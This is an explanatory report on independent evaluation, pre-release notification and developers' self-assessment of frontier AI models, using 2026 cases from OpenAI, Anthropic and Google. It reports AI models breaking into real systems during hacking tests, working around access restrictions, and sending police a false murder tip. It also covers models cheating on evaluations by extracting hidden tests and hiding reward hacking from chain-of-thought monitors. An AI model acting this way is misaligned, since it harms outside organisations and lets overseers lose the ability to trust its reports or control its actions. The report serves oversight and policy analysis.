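# Independent evaluation and pre-release notification of frontier AI models

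## Who tests a frontier model, and at what points before release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier as long as its performance is no more than a year behind the best. Laws define the term differently, often by the amount of computing used in training. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop these models. They do most of the safety testing themselves and mostly decide for themselves when a model is ready for release.

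Independent evaluation means that someone outside the developer does part of the testing. Pre-release notification means that the developer tells a government body about a model before releasing it to the public. Either can happen without the other, since a government may be told about a model it has no means of testing, and a private laboratory may test a model without any government knowing about it.

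An evaluation tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. For example, OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, and the model got 56% entirely right, compared with about 31% for a strong human expert (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). An audit checks whether a developer's claims and practices meet a stated standard, using information that the public does not have. An auditor might read OpenAI's internal logs to confirm that no employee used Astra as a coding agent before the model had passed the tests the company requires. A model can do well in an evaluation while its developer ignores its own rules, so Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for outside evaluators, want audits to cover the whole company.

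### Training

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, is a convenient example because the company wrote publicly about the model's development, internal use and release.

Outsiders see less of training than of any other stage. The developer's staff know that a training run is under way, and normally only they can test the model's intermediate versions (checkpoints) or halt the run. The usual measure of a run's size is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would take about 116 days to reach 10^26 operations, a threshold common in American rules.

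OpenAI halted part of Astra's training because of what other models had done. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI had not publicly named and has since deactivated. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, reported that OpenAI did not know of the attack until a week after it happened, so even the developer may not know everything its models do during testing. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused certain frontier training for two weeks. It paused some larger runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the main one on August 28.

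A further delay came from OpenAI's safety framework. A safety framework is a developer's written rules on which capabilities count as dangerous and what the developer will do when a model has them. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

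On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Astra being at this level and would slow development until it had the right safeguards. According to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay the release.

OpenAI both wrote the rule and judged whether Astra met it, which is the usual arrangement. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, found that developers' policies set conditions for halting development and deployment when safeguards fall short. But developers can change those conditions. In February 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic rolled back its commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control it.

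### Internal use

The developer's employees use a model before any release. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* reports that this period lasts months for the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. During this time, the public normally does not know that the model exists, and an outside evaluator can test it only if the developer offers access.

The company also holds the power to stop internal use. OpenAI required Astra to pass a set of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model stays within the limits people set for it, before any internal use. The model then went through a period of restricted use before employees could use it widely as a coding agent. Automatic monitors watched all work in which the model used tools, and paged staff who could shut a task down. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review before it gave employees broader use of an earlier model, Claude Mythos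 Preview, as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviors emerged only later, during monitored use, a weakness Anthropic itself acknowledged. A one-day check cannot closely reproduce weeks of long-running tasks on a live network.

Most of AI developers' legal duties begin when they release a system to outsiders, and they have had to disclose little about internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts this with medicines, where a company must submit trial protocols and results to the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) recommended that developers test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. The Hugging Face attack is strong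 evidence for that view, since one of the models that harmed an outside company was not available to outside customers.

Newer rules in California, New York and the European Union call for some private reporting. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* suggests that these reports could cover the model's capabilities, what the company uses it for, the safety measures around it, and who governs its use.

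### Outside evaluators and selected partners

Some outsiders get access to a model before the public, either to test it or to use it. OpenAI gave Astra to several evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Astra's alignment and how easily people could monitor its reasoning. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, received pre-release versions, including a "helpful-only" one that does not refuse dangerous requests. Irregular, a security company, ran hacking challenges, and four private firms looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

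At least two of the testers were short of time. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had three days, and it had high-volume access to a version with readable reasoning on only two of them. AISI could not complete its tests of how well people could monitor Astra while it worked as an agent.

Short access limits elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability in a test through prompts, tools, extra training or computing time. For example, OpenAI's experts let Astra direct up to 64 helper agents against a web browser. Astra broke in after 29 hours, but the experts found that this build lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. A tester with three days of access has time for only one attempt of that length.

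How evaluators score refusals can move a result across a threshold. Astra scored 63% on a test of hands-on biological know-how, below the expert baseline of 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers to get an upper bound on ability, the score was 90%. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model could do.

Astra's evaluators may have had better conditions than most. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that researchers often share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly hit its usage limits. Brundage and colleagues add that evaluators usually get non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence when testing happens, what it covers and what evaluators publish.

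Partners, a separate group, may receive a product earlier than the public does, and in a more capable version. OpenAI reserved Astra's most advanced hacking abilities for a few "alpha testers". Forlini reported that these testers included the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name the organizations.

OpenAI still made the launch decision itself. Its internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and its leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient. Even so, a government can pressure a developer at this point. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit its previous model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider release, according to a single unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called it the first request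 of its kind to an American AI company.

### Public release

On release day the model becomes public, and any customer can test it within the limits of the product. The developer usually also publishes a system card that day, which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI published the card for Astra on September 3 with a summary, *Safety overview* (2026), and revised the card on September 9, 22 and 29. The first revision, made when the public had already had the model for six days, expanded on the limits of the alignment tests and added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

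A developer can withdraw a released model, and a government can sometimes force it to do so using powers written for other purposes. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and that the company saw no way to comply except to switch the models off for everyone. Officials had told Anthropic that they acted after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and that other companies' models were also vulnerable to it. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* recounts that customers got access back on July 1. The government acted only after the models' release, and export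 controls could not block the dangerous use without blocking other uses too.

### Publishing, notifying, waiting and asking permission

People debating advance notice often conflate four duties that a law might place on a developer. These duties differ in what happens if a government dislikes what it learns.

| Duty | What the government gets | If the government objects |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | The same document as everyone else, usually on release day | The model is already out |
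| Notify | Private knowledge of the model before release | It can ask for changes or use other powers, but the developer may release at any time |
| Notify and wait | Private knowledge and a fixed period in which to act | It must find a legal ground to intervene before the period ends |
| Obtain permission | A decision over the release | The model stays unreleased |

A system card is a form of publication. OpenAI's message to the White House in August was a voluntary notification. The nearest American example of a waiting period is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a voluntary review in which the government has 30 days to examine a model before other trusted partners receive it, without any licensing or preclearance. The United States requires permission for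 new medicines, which a company may not sell until the regulator approves them.

People most easily confuse waiting periods with permission requirements, because both delay a release. But if the agency is short of staff and never replies, a developer under a waiting period can release when the time runs out, while one that needs permission still cannot. A power to block is different again, because the developer may release unless the government acts. Anthropic objected to the Commerce directive but said that it favored giving the government such a power through a transparent process set out in statute.

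Practice can also differ from the legal form. The White House made a request of OpenAI over GPT-5.6, but limiting a release to partners the government approves works much like permission for those partners. None of the four duties by itself gives an evaluator access to the model, so a law has to provide for testing separately.

### How outside testing began

Outside testing before release is a recent practice. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, test whether early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. The center's evaluation team, which later became METR, could not train the model further to bring out hidden abilities and never had access to the final version.

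Governments set up their own testers that November, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park in England. The UK founded the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, and the United States announced a counterpart. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the American body kept largely the same function when the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

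Developers were slow to give outside evaluators access to their models. A 2024 essay, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, found only one recent public case of a developer giving an evaluator a model before release, and judged that Google DeepMind had shared only a minimal amount with the UK institute. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they chose themselves. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to give the US institute access to new models before and after release, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government* in Communications of the ACM.

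The exception was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense, to require reports from any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to tell the government about the training, their protection of the finished model against theft, and the results of their safety tests. The order imposed no waiting period and left the decision to release with the developer. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not completed it when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

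The federal government's regular access to unreleased models then depended on agreements with developers. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, has since renegotiated the earlier agreements and made new ones with more companies. The revocation left open who, apart from the developer, checks that a model is as safe as the developer believes, and who outside the company learns of the model early enough to act.

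## How developers assess their own models, and the faults on record

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, it chose which dangers to test for, decided how much ability would count as dangerous, ran most of the tests and judged its own safeguards. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contains the rules for this work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, dated the day of the release, gives the results. Google follows a similar sequence in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), where the chapter on each kind of misuse covers threat models, then tests against thresholds, then outside testing and a conclusion.

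### Choosing the threats

A developer starts with threat modeling, or working out who could do serious harm with a model and how. Under its framework, Anthropic assessed Opus 5.5 for help with chemical and biological weapons, the ability to automate AI research, and misalignment (acting against its developer's intentions). It reported its tests of hacking ability separately.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers a different list of four areas: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation. Google's approach to misalignment was only exploratory at that time, but its Gemini 4 Argon report, a year later, has a long chapter on loss of control. Google assesses manipulation against a threshold. Anthropic tested how well Opus 5.5 could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign, but it reported the result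 among its tests of the model as an agent, outside the framework's risk areas. The same ability could therefore trigger extra precautions at Google but only be reported as a test result at Anthropic.

The choice of threats also limits what a reassuring conclusion covers. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) argued that its models from that summer posed no significant risk of "sabotage", which it defined as autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report excluded flattering users, cheating on software tests, and threats centered on deliberate misuse by people. Anthropic stated these limits, but a reader who remembers only the conclusion will think it covers more than it does.

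Developers add some threats to the list only after something goes wrong. During 2026, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real systems during tests of their hacking skill. On September 1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophe from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because the incidents had made the company less certain. (Fable and Mythos are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, respectively.) According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the company then broadened its alignment tests to cover longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modeled on real incidents, but the testing still has limits.

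### Setting the thresholds

Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, but not the higher one, CB-2. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

No test score corresponds directly to replacing a rare expert, so Anthropic has to argue from several kinds of evidence. For Opus 5.5 it relied heavily on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that, in Anthropic's judgment, kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. But Anthropic had made that judgment only three weeks earlier and held it "with some uncertainty", which carries over to Opus 5.5. Comparing each model only with the last could also miss a large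 gain in ability that builds up through modest steps. A developer can guard against this by also testing every model against a fixed standard, such as the expert baselines that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra.

For automated AI research, Anthropic looked for a sustained doubling in its pace of development that it could attribute to AI, and found none in its internal measures. This result depends on the company's estimate of how fast its researchers would have worked without AI, and the company holds the records needed to make that estimate.

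Anthropic noted that external testing was consistent with its determination. METR had tested Opus 5.5 over ten business days and considered whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic. But METR (2026) cautioned that it had not intended to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Both statements can be true, but someone who read only Anthropic's summary could mistakenly think METR had checked the threshold.

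Developers can also rewrite the framework. Google issued its framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025, though the dates alone do not show whether it made its thresholds stricter or looser. Anthropic loosened its framework in February 2026 by rolling back its pause commitment, which changed how it would respond to a dangerous model but not how much ability counts as dangerous. To show that a developer moved a threshold because a model was about to cross it, an outsider would need the old and new wording and the model's test results from the time of the change. Developers normally keep those results private until release.

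In at least one case, a developer erred toward caution. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards before it had determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them.

### Building tests and drawing out ability

A test can show that a model is below a threshold only if the model fails some of it, and it has become harder to write tasks that models fail. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June, but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities without more hard tasks. METR still thought the model unlikely to be able to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on background trends and information from Anthropic. Developers' own testers face the same shortage of hard tasks.

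Models also cheat on evaluations. METR (2026) detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than by any public model it had run on the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests used to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR found that its measurement of the model's ability depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts. Counting a cheated task as a success may overstate the model's ability, while counting it as a failure may understate it, because the model might have been able to complete the task without cheating. A developer that reports one score without explaining how it counted cheating therefore omits information that can change the result.

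Sometimes the test that would reveal a risk does not exist when a model is released. Cheng (2026) pointed to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as an example in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. The model is unusually good at controlling its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Developers read this reasoning to catch misbehavior, so a model that controls it well may be harder to monitor. Nobody knew Gemini 3.1 Pro had this ability at its release because CoTControl, the benchmark that measures it, came later.

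Refusals can hide a model's abilities, so Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the additional safeguards it applies in production. For the influence campaign test, it used a "helpful-only" variant, which was more capable than Claude Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. A model might also recognize a test and deliberately underperform. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on this possibility in its assessment of weapons risks.

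Outsiders can't easily tell how much time developers spend testing their own models. Anthropic published the cards for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 three weeks apart, but its staff may have tested both models at once. More is public about outside testers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that some had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. They argue that more time lets testers design tests for the particular model, debug them and run them again. The same should be true for a developer's own staff.

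### Judging the safeguards and signing off

Once a model reaches a threshold, the developer must decide whether its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It also uses classifiers, automatic filters that block dangerous exchanges. It temporarily set a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it worked to make the classifiers block fewer harmless requests.

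Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. How reassuring that is depends on how hard and how long people looked. The company had also tested Fable 5, a model the government restricted in June over a way to bypass its safeguards.

Anthropic's summary of its results for Opus 5.5 includes unflattering findings, which suggests that it was not meant only as advertising. Without the production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared. It also helped most often with legitimate and dual-use security work, so the model seems to have become more willing to help in general. In longer conversations, it did worse than before on requests about tracking people and about influence operations.

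However, most results in the summary are comparisons with earlier Claude models, such as "slightly lower" or "comparable". These show the direction of a change, but someone deciding whether to let the model work on a hospital's network would also need to know how often it obeys a malicious request, and whether the earlier model was safe enough to serve as the standard.

Anthropic's final judgment on misalignment for Opus 5.5 was that the risk of catastrophic harm remained low, as set out in its August risk report. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, so a model released between reports may be judged partly on the assessment in the previous one. The summaries give no probabilities for "low" and "very low", so a reader cannot tell how far the estimate moved after the summer's incidents. The change in the estimate did not prevent the release of either Fable 5.1 or Opus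 5.5.

### Writing the system card

Late publication is the easiest fault to document, because it only requires comparing two dates. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Google published its safety report in April 2025, weeks after releasing the model. An AI governance expert called the report "meager" and "worrisome". xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, but its *Grok 4 model card* (2025) is dated August 20 and describes versions that customers were already using. In both cases, people used the model for weeks without the developer's main account of its risks.

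Google's reports have since become much longer. The Gemini 4 Argon report runs to more than 90 pages, but a long report can still omit what a reader needs. Brundage and colleagues find that public information rarely covers the precise conditions of an evaluation, whether its conclusions hold in other settings, or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. Charnock and colleagues add that outsiders could interpret a result more accurately if they knew whether the developer had tested the released model or a version with extra training. They also warn that a developer can select its best runs for publication.

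Suppose a developer reports that its model completed 40% of a set of hacking tasks. That could be the average of ten attempts or the best of them. The model might have had an hour for each task, or a week, and it might have refused a third of the tasks. Each of these details changes what 40% means for risk.

Charnock and colleagues surveyed published evaluation reports to classify kinds of access, and Brundage and colleagues were arguing for audits, so their work is better evidence that these gaps exist than of how common they are. Brundage and colleagues also accept that many safety details should stay confidential, because a full description of a biological test or a security weakness could help an attacker. They add that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it.

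### Google's accidental penalty

Two disclosures from October 2026 revealed faults that outsiders could hardly have found. One, from Google, concerned reward hacking, in which a model in training earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. For instance, a programming model might write code that recognizes the tests and returns the expected answers. Such plans often appear in a model's chain of thought, where developers may notice them.

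In their October 13 post *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) described a training run in which Google had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model could then lower its penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them.

According to a passage from the Gemini 4 Argon report that Cheng reproduced, language associated with hacking fell by 61% during training, while features of the model's solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

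These percentages measure different things, and the last two are shares of all shortcuts. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by about 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number taken silently would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46. A developer that monitored only the model's language would have seen a large improvement while the behavior got worse.

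Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, and the model mentioned hacking roughly as often at the end as at the start. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the model's silence about hacking, although two runs are limited evidence about other models. Dragan and Popa used the case to explain why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

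Much of this counts in Google's favor. It went back to an existing run, measured the effect, compared it with another run and published figures that embarrassed it. The run was small and not part of any production model. An outside evaluator testing the finished Gemini 4 Argon could not have made the discovery, because it depended on training records. For the same reason, outsiders must rely on Google's account of the numbers and of how far the mistake reached.

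### Anthropic's break-ins and the false police tip

Anthropic searched its own records over the summer before its October disclosure. On July 30 it reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests built by an evaluation partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

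Anthropic had found the three incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while gathering files for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, which had happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

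Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Few outsiders could search on that scale. But Anthropic used its own model as the reviewer, and if Claude tends to treat a certain kind of agent behavior as acceptable, it may also fail to flag that behavior in a transcript.

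The models' belief that they were in a simulation explains only part of what they did. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of harm and attacked anyway. The company published that transcript for others to study. In the models' favor, Anthropic reported that they kept to their assigned exercise, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to hide evidence.

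On October 9 came Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes four kinds of behavior on real websites and servers:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages.

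Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal and the behavior much less serious than the break-ins. It attributed most of the cases to what it calls persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given.

The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5. In an automated test, Anthropic had the model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send information to the Philadelphia police, and filled in the tip form for an unsolved killing. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the site had given no description.

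Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the test instructions. The people who wrote them forbade Claude to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out sending forms. Claude used a form to send the police the false tip.

Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after it was sent and six days after the release of Opus 5.5. It told the police on October 7, met them the next day and published its report the day after that. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The full delay, from the tip to the notice, was 81 days. Anthropic was unaware of the tip for most of that time,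 so the larger failure was in monitoring. The September search had included many non-cyber evaluations, but it was meant to find incidents as serious as a break-in, and a false tip may not have met that standard.

The harm was small. The website's system had marked the tip as spam, it never reached the center that vets tips, and the police found no breach of their systems. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police did not know about the message until Anthropic told them. Without the company's review, the message would probably have stayed in the spam records as another false tip from an unknown sender.

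After the discovery, Anthropic shut down the automated process and added a validation step for future tests. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behavior, and said it was changing Claude's training. It did not name the affected organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is a reasonable precaution, but it prevents the public from checking most of the cases that Anthropic calls minimal.

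Outside evaluators have had similar failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organizations. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, as was its standard practice for hacking tests until then. AISI published its own report on August 4.

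## Whether the weaknesses of self-assessment are structural

*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) calls self-evaluation by developers "structurally incapable of ensuring safety". If that is right, someone outside the company has to do part of the evaluation, because developers cannot fix the faults with more staff and better habits, as they otherwise might. But people often use "structural" to mean little more than "serious", so the term needs a definition under which the claim could be false.

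A weakness is structural if it follows from the developer's position, so that it would remain even if the company had honest, skilled staff and ample funds. The developer owns the model, earns money from releasing it, competes with other developers and keeps the records of its tests. Late system cards are not a structural weakness by this definition, because companies in much the same position differ on them. xAI published its card for Grok 4 weeks after the release, while OpenAI published its card for Astra the day the model was released.

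A weakness of self-assessment is not structural if outside evaluators share it. If a team cannot measure a model's hacking ability from inside the company, and still cannot after moving to an independent laboratory with the same access, the problem is the science of testing.

Williams and Scurrell give three causes: commercial incentives to release, internal testers who are mostly adult technical professionals, and testing only at intervals before release. Only the incentives clearly fit the definition. A developer can hire people who understand how a child or a confused older adult would respond to a chatbot, and it can keep monitoring a model after release. Williams and Scurrell argue that testing teams under deadline pressure have little reason to bring in such experts, but in that case the incentives are the underlying cause. Outside evaluators who get a model for three days see even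 less of how people use it. No evaluator can *ensure* safety, so the quoted standard would also rule out the outside testing Williams and Scurrell recommend.

Brundage and colleagues distinguish developers' limited ability to foresee risks from their misaligned incentives, and call only the incentives a "structural conflict of interest". Four features of the developer's position could each make self-assessment structurally weak: other people bear much of the harm, competitors gain if the developer delays, the developer chooses the standard it is measured against, and only the developer sees the unfavorable results.

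### Other people bear much of the harm

Suppose a developer has finished a model. Its staff honestly estimate a 1% chance that the model will cause a major incident, and two more months of work on the safeguards would cut that chance to 0.2%. An incident would do $50 billion of damage, of which the developer would bear $5 billion through lawsuits, fines and lost customers. Waiting two months would cost the developer $200 million in profit and its customers $100 million in benefits. These figures are hypothetical.

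| | The developer alone | Everyone, including the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from an incident | $5 billion | $50 billion |
| Expected damage avoided by waiting | $40 million | $400 million |
| Cost of waiting | $200 million | $300 million |
| Better choice | Release now | Wait |

The extra work lowers the chance of an incident by 0.8 percentage points, and 0.8% of $5 billion is $40 million. A developer that counts only its own losses won't spend $200 million to save $40 million, so it releases the model, even though waiting would have been worth the cost for society as a whole.

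Nobody in this example lied or miscalculated. The developer could include its 1% estimate in the system card. An outside evaluator who reached the same estimate would change the decision only if publishing that estimate made an incident more expensive for the developer or gave a government grounds to delay the release.

Such a developer waits only if the drop in probability, multiplied by the loss it would bear, exceeds its own cost of waiting. Here, it would wait if it had to bear more than $25 billion, half of the damage. But if the delay cost customers $300 million instead of $100 million, waiting would cost $500 million in total, and releasing the model now would be better overall.

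Nobody knows what share of the damage a real developer would bear, but the share probably falls as the disaster gets larger, because shareholders lose nothing more once the damage exceeds everything the company owns. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion, which is enough to pay for the hypothetical incident in full if a court ordered it to, but not for a disaster many times larger. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company warned in its October filing to sell shares to the public that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

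The headline of a commentary by Chakravorti (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, is a complaint that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else. The filing's focus on investors is weak evidence about how Anthropic decides on releases, since the purpose of a prospectus is to warn investors. But it shows that shareholders have a legal right to be warned, which the rest of the public lacks.

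### Rivals punish delay

Now suppose a competitor is about to release a similar model. If the developer waits, some of its customers will switch, and its cost of waiting rises from $200 million to $600 million. The extra $400 million goes to the competitor, so it is not a loss to society. If the competitor's model is safe, waiting is still better for society as a whole.

Even a developer that had to pay for all the damage would now release early, since waiting would save it $400 million and cost it $600 million. Rivalry is therefore a separate cause that full liability would not remove. A rule requiring both companies to wait could remove it, because neither would then lose customers to the other. If the competitor's model is just as dangerous, one company's delay also prevents less harm, which gives that company another reason not to wait.

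Anthropic's conduct fits this pattern. In February it rolled back its commitment to pause training. In Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, the company will slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort, and claims it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. According to the website The State of AI, Coxon, a researcher who joined Anthropic in 2026 for its safety reputation, described the safety work there as sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving.

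But OpenAI's voluntary pauses in the summer of 2026 show that a developer can tolerate some delay. They came after its models had attacked another company, so they may be weak evidence of how long a developer would pause over a danger that had not yet harmed anyone.

Competition can also discourage outside checks. Brundage and colleagues point out that audits cost money, so if only some developers take part, the careful ones pay while the others make similar safety claims for less.

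### The developer picks the yardstick

Astra's score for practical biology was above or below the expert baseline depending on how OpenAI counted refusals. An honest, skilled team could defend either scoring method, and no accepted standard settles which one should be used to decide whether to release a model. A developer that makes this choice itself has a financial stake in the result.

Staff may not notice this influence. Brundage and colleagues cite research on groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves and explain away warnings together. A developer can reduce the problem by fixing its thresholds and scoring rules before it sees any results, but its position still allows it to change those rules later.

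A developer that hires an outside evaluator keeps its power over its own assessment unless someone else also sets the standard. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 without intending to check any of Anthropic's thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) attributes the value of third parties partly to their diversity and partly to their lack of commercial and contractual ties to developers. It distinguishes them from "second-party" contractors, who work for the developer.

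### Only the developer sees the unfavorable results

According to a well-known argument in economics, companies gain nothing by hiding bad results. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) traces it to papers that Grossman and Milgrom each published in 1981.

In a hypothetical market, five developers have models with safety scores of 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20. Each developer knows its own score and can prove it for free. Buyers know the five scores but not which model has which.

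Suppose five developers have models that score 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20. If every developer stays silent, buyers treat each model as a 60, the average. The developer with 100 therefore publishes its score. The other four now average 50, so the developer with 80 publishes too, and the average of the rest falls to 40. The developer with 60 publishes next, followed by the one with 40. Buyers then know that the last silent developer has a 20.

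Economists call this process unraveling. Dranove and Jin list eight conditions for it, and frontier AI meets few of them. If unraveling worked for frontier models, governments would not need to require disclosure, because buyers would assume the worst about any developer that disclosed nothing.

The argument assumes that sellers know the quality of their own products, but developers often do not know what their models can do. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when some sellers are uninformed, those with bad results can stay silent and pass for uninformed ones. Similarly, a developer that publishes nothing about sabotage may have found evidence of it or may never have tested for it.

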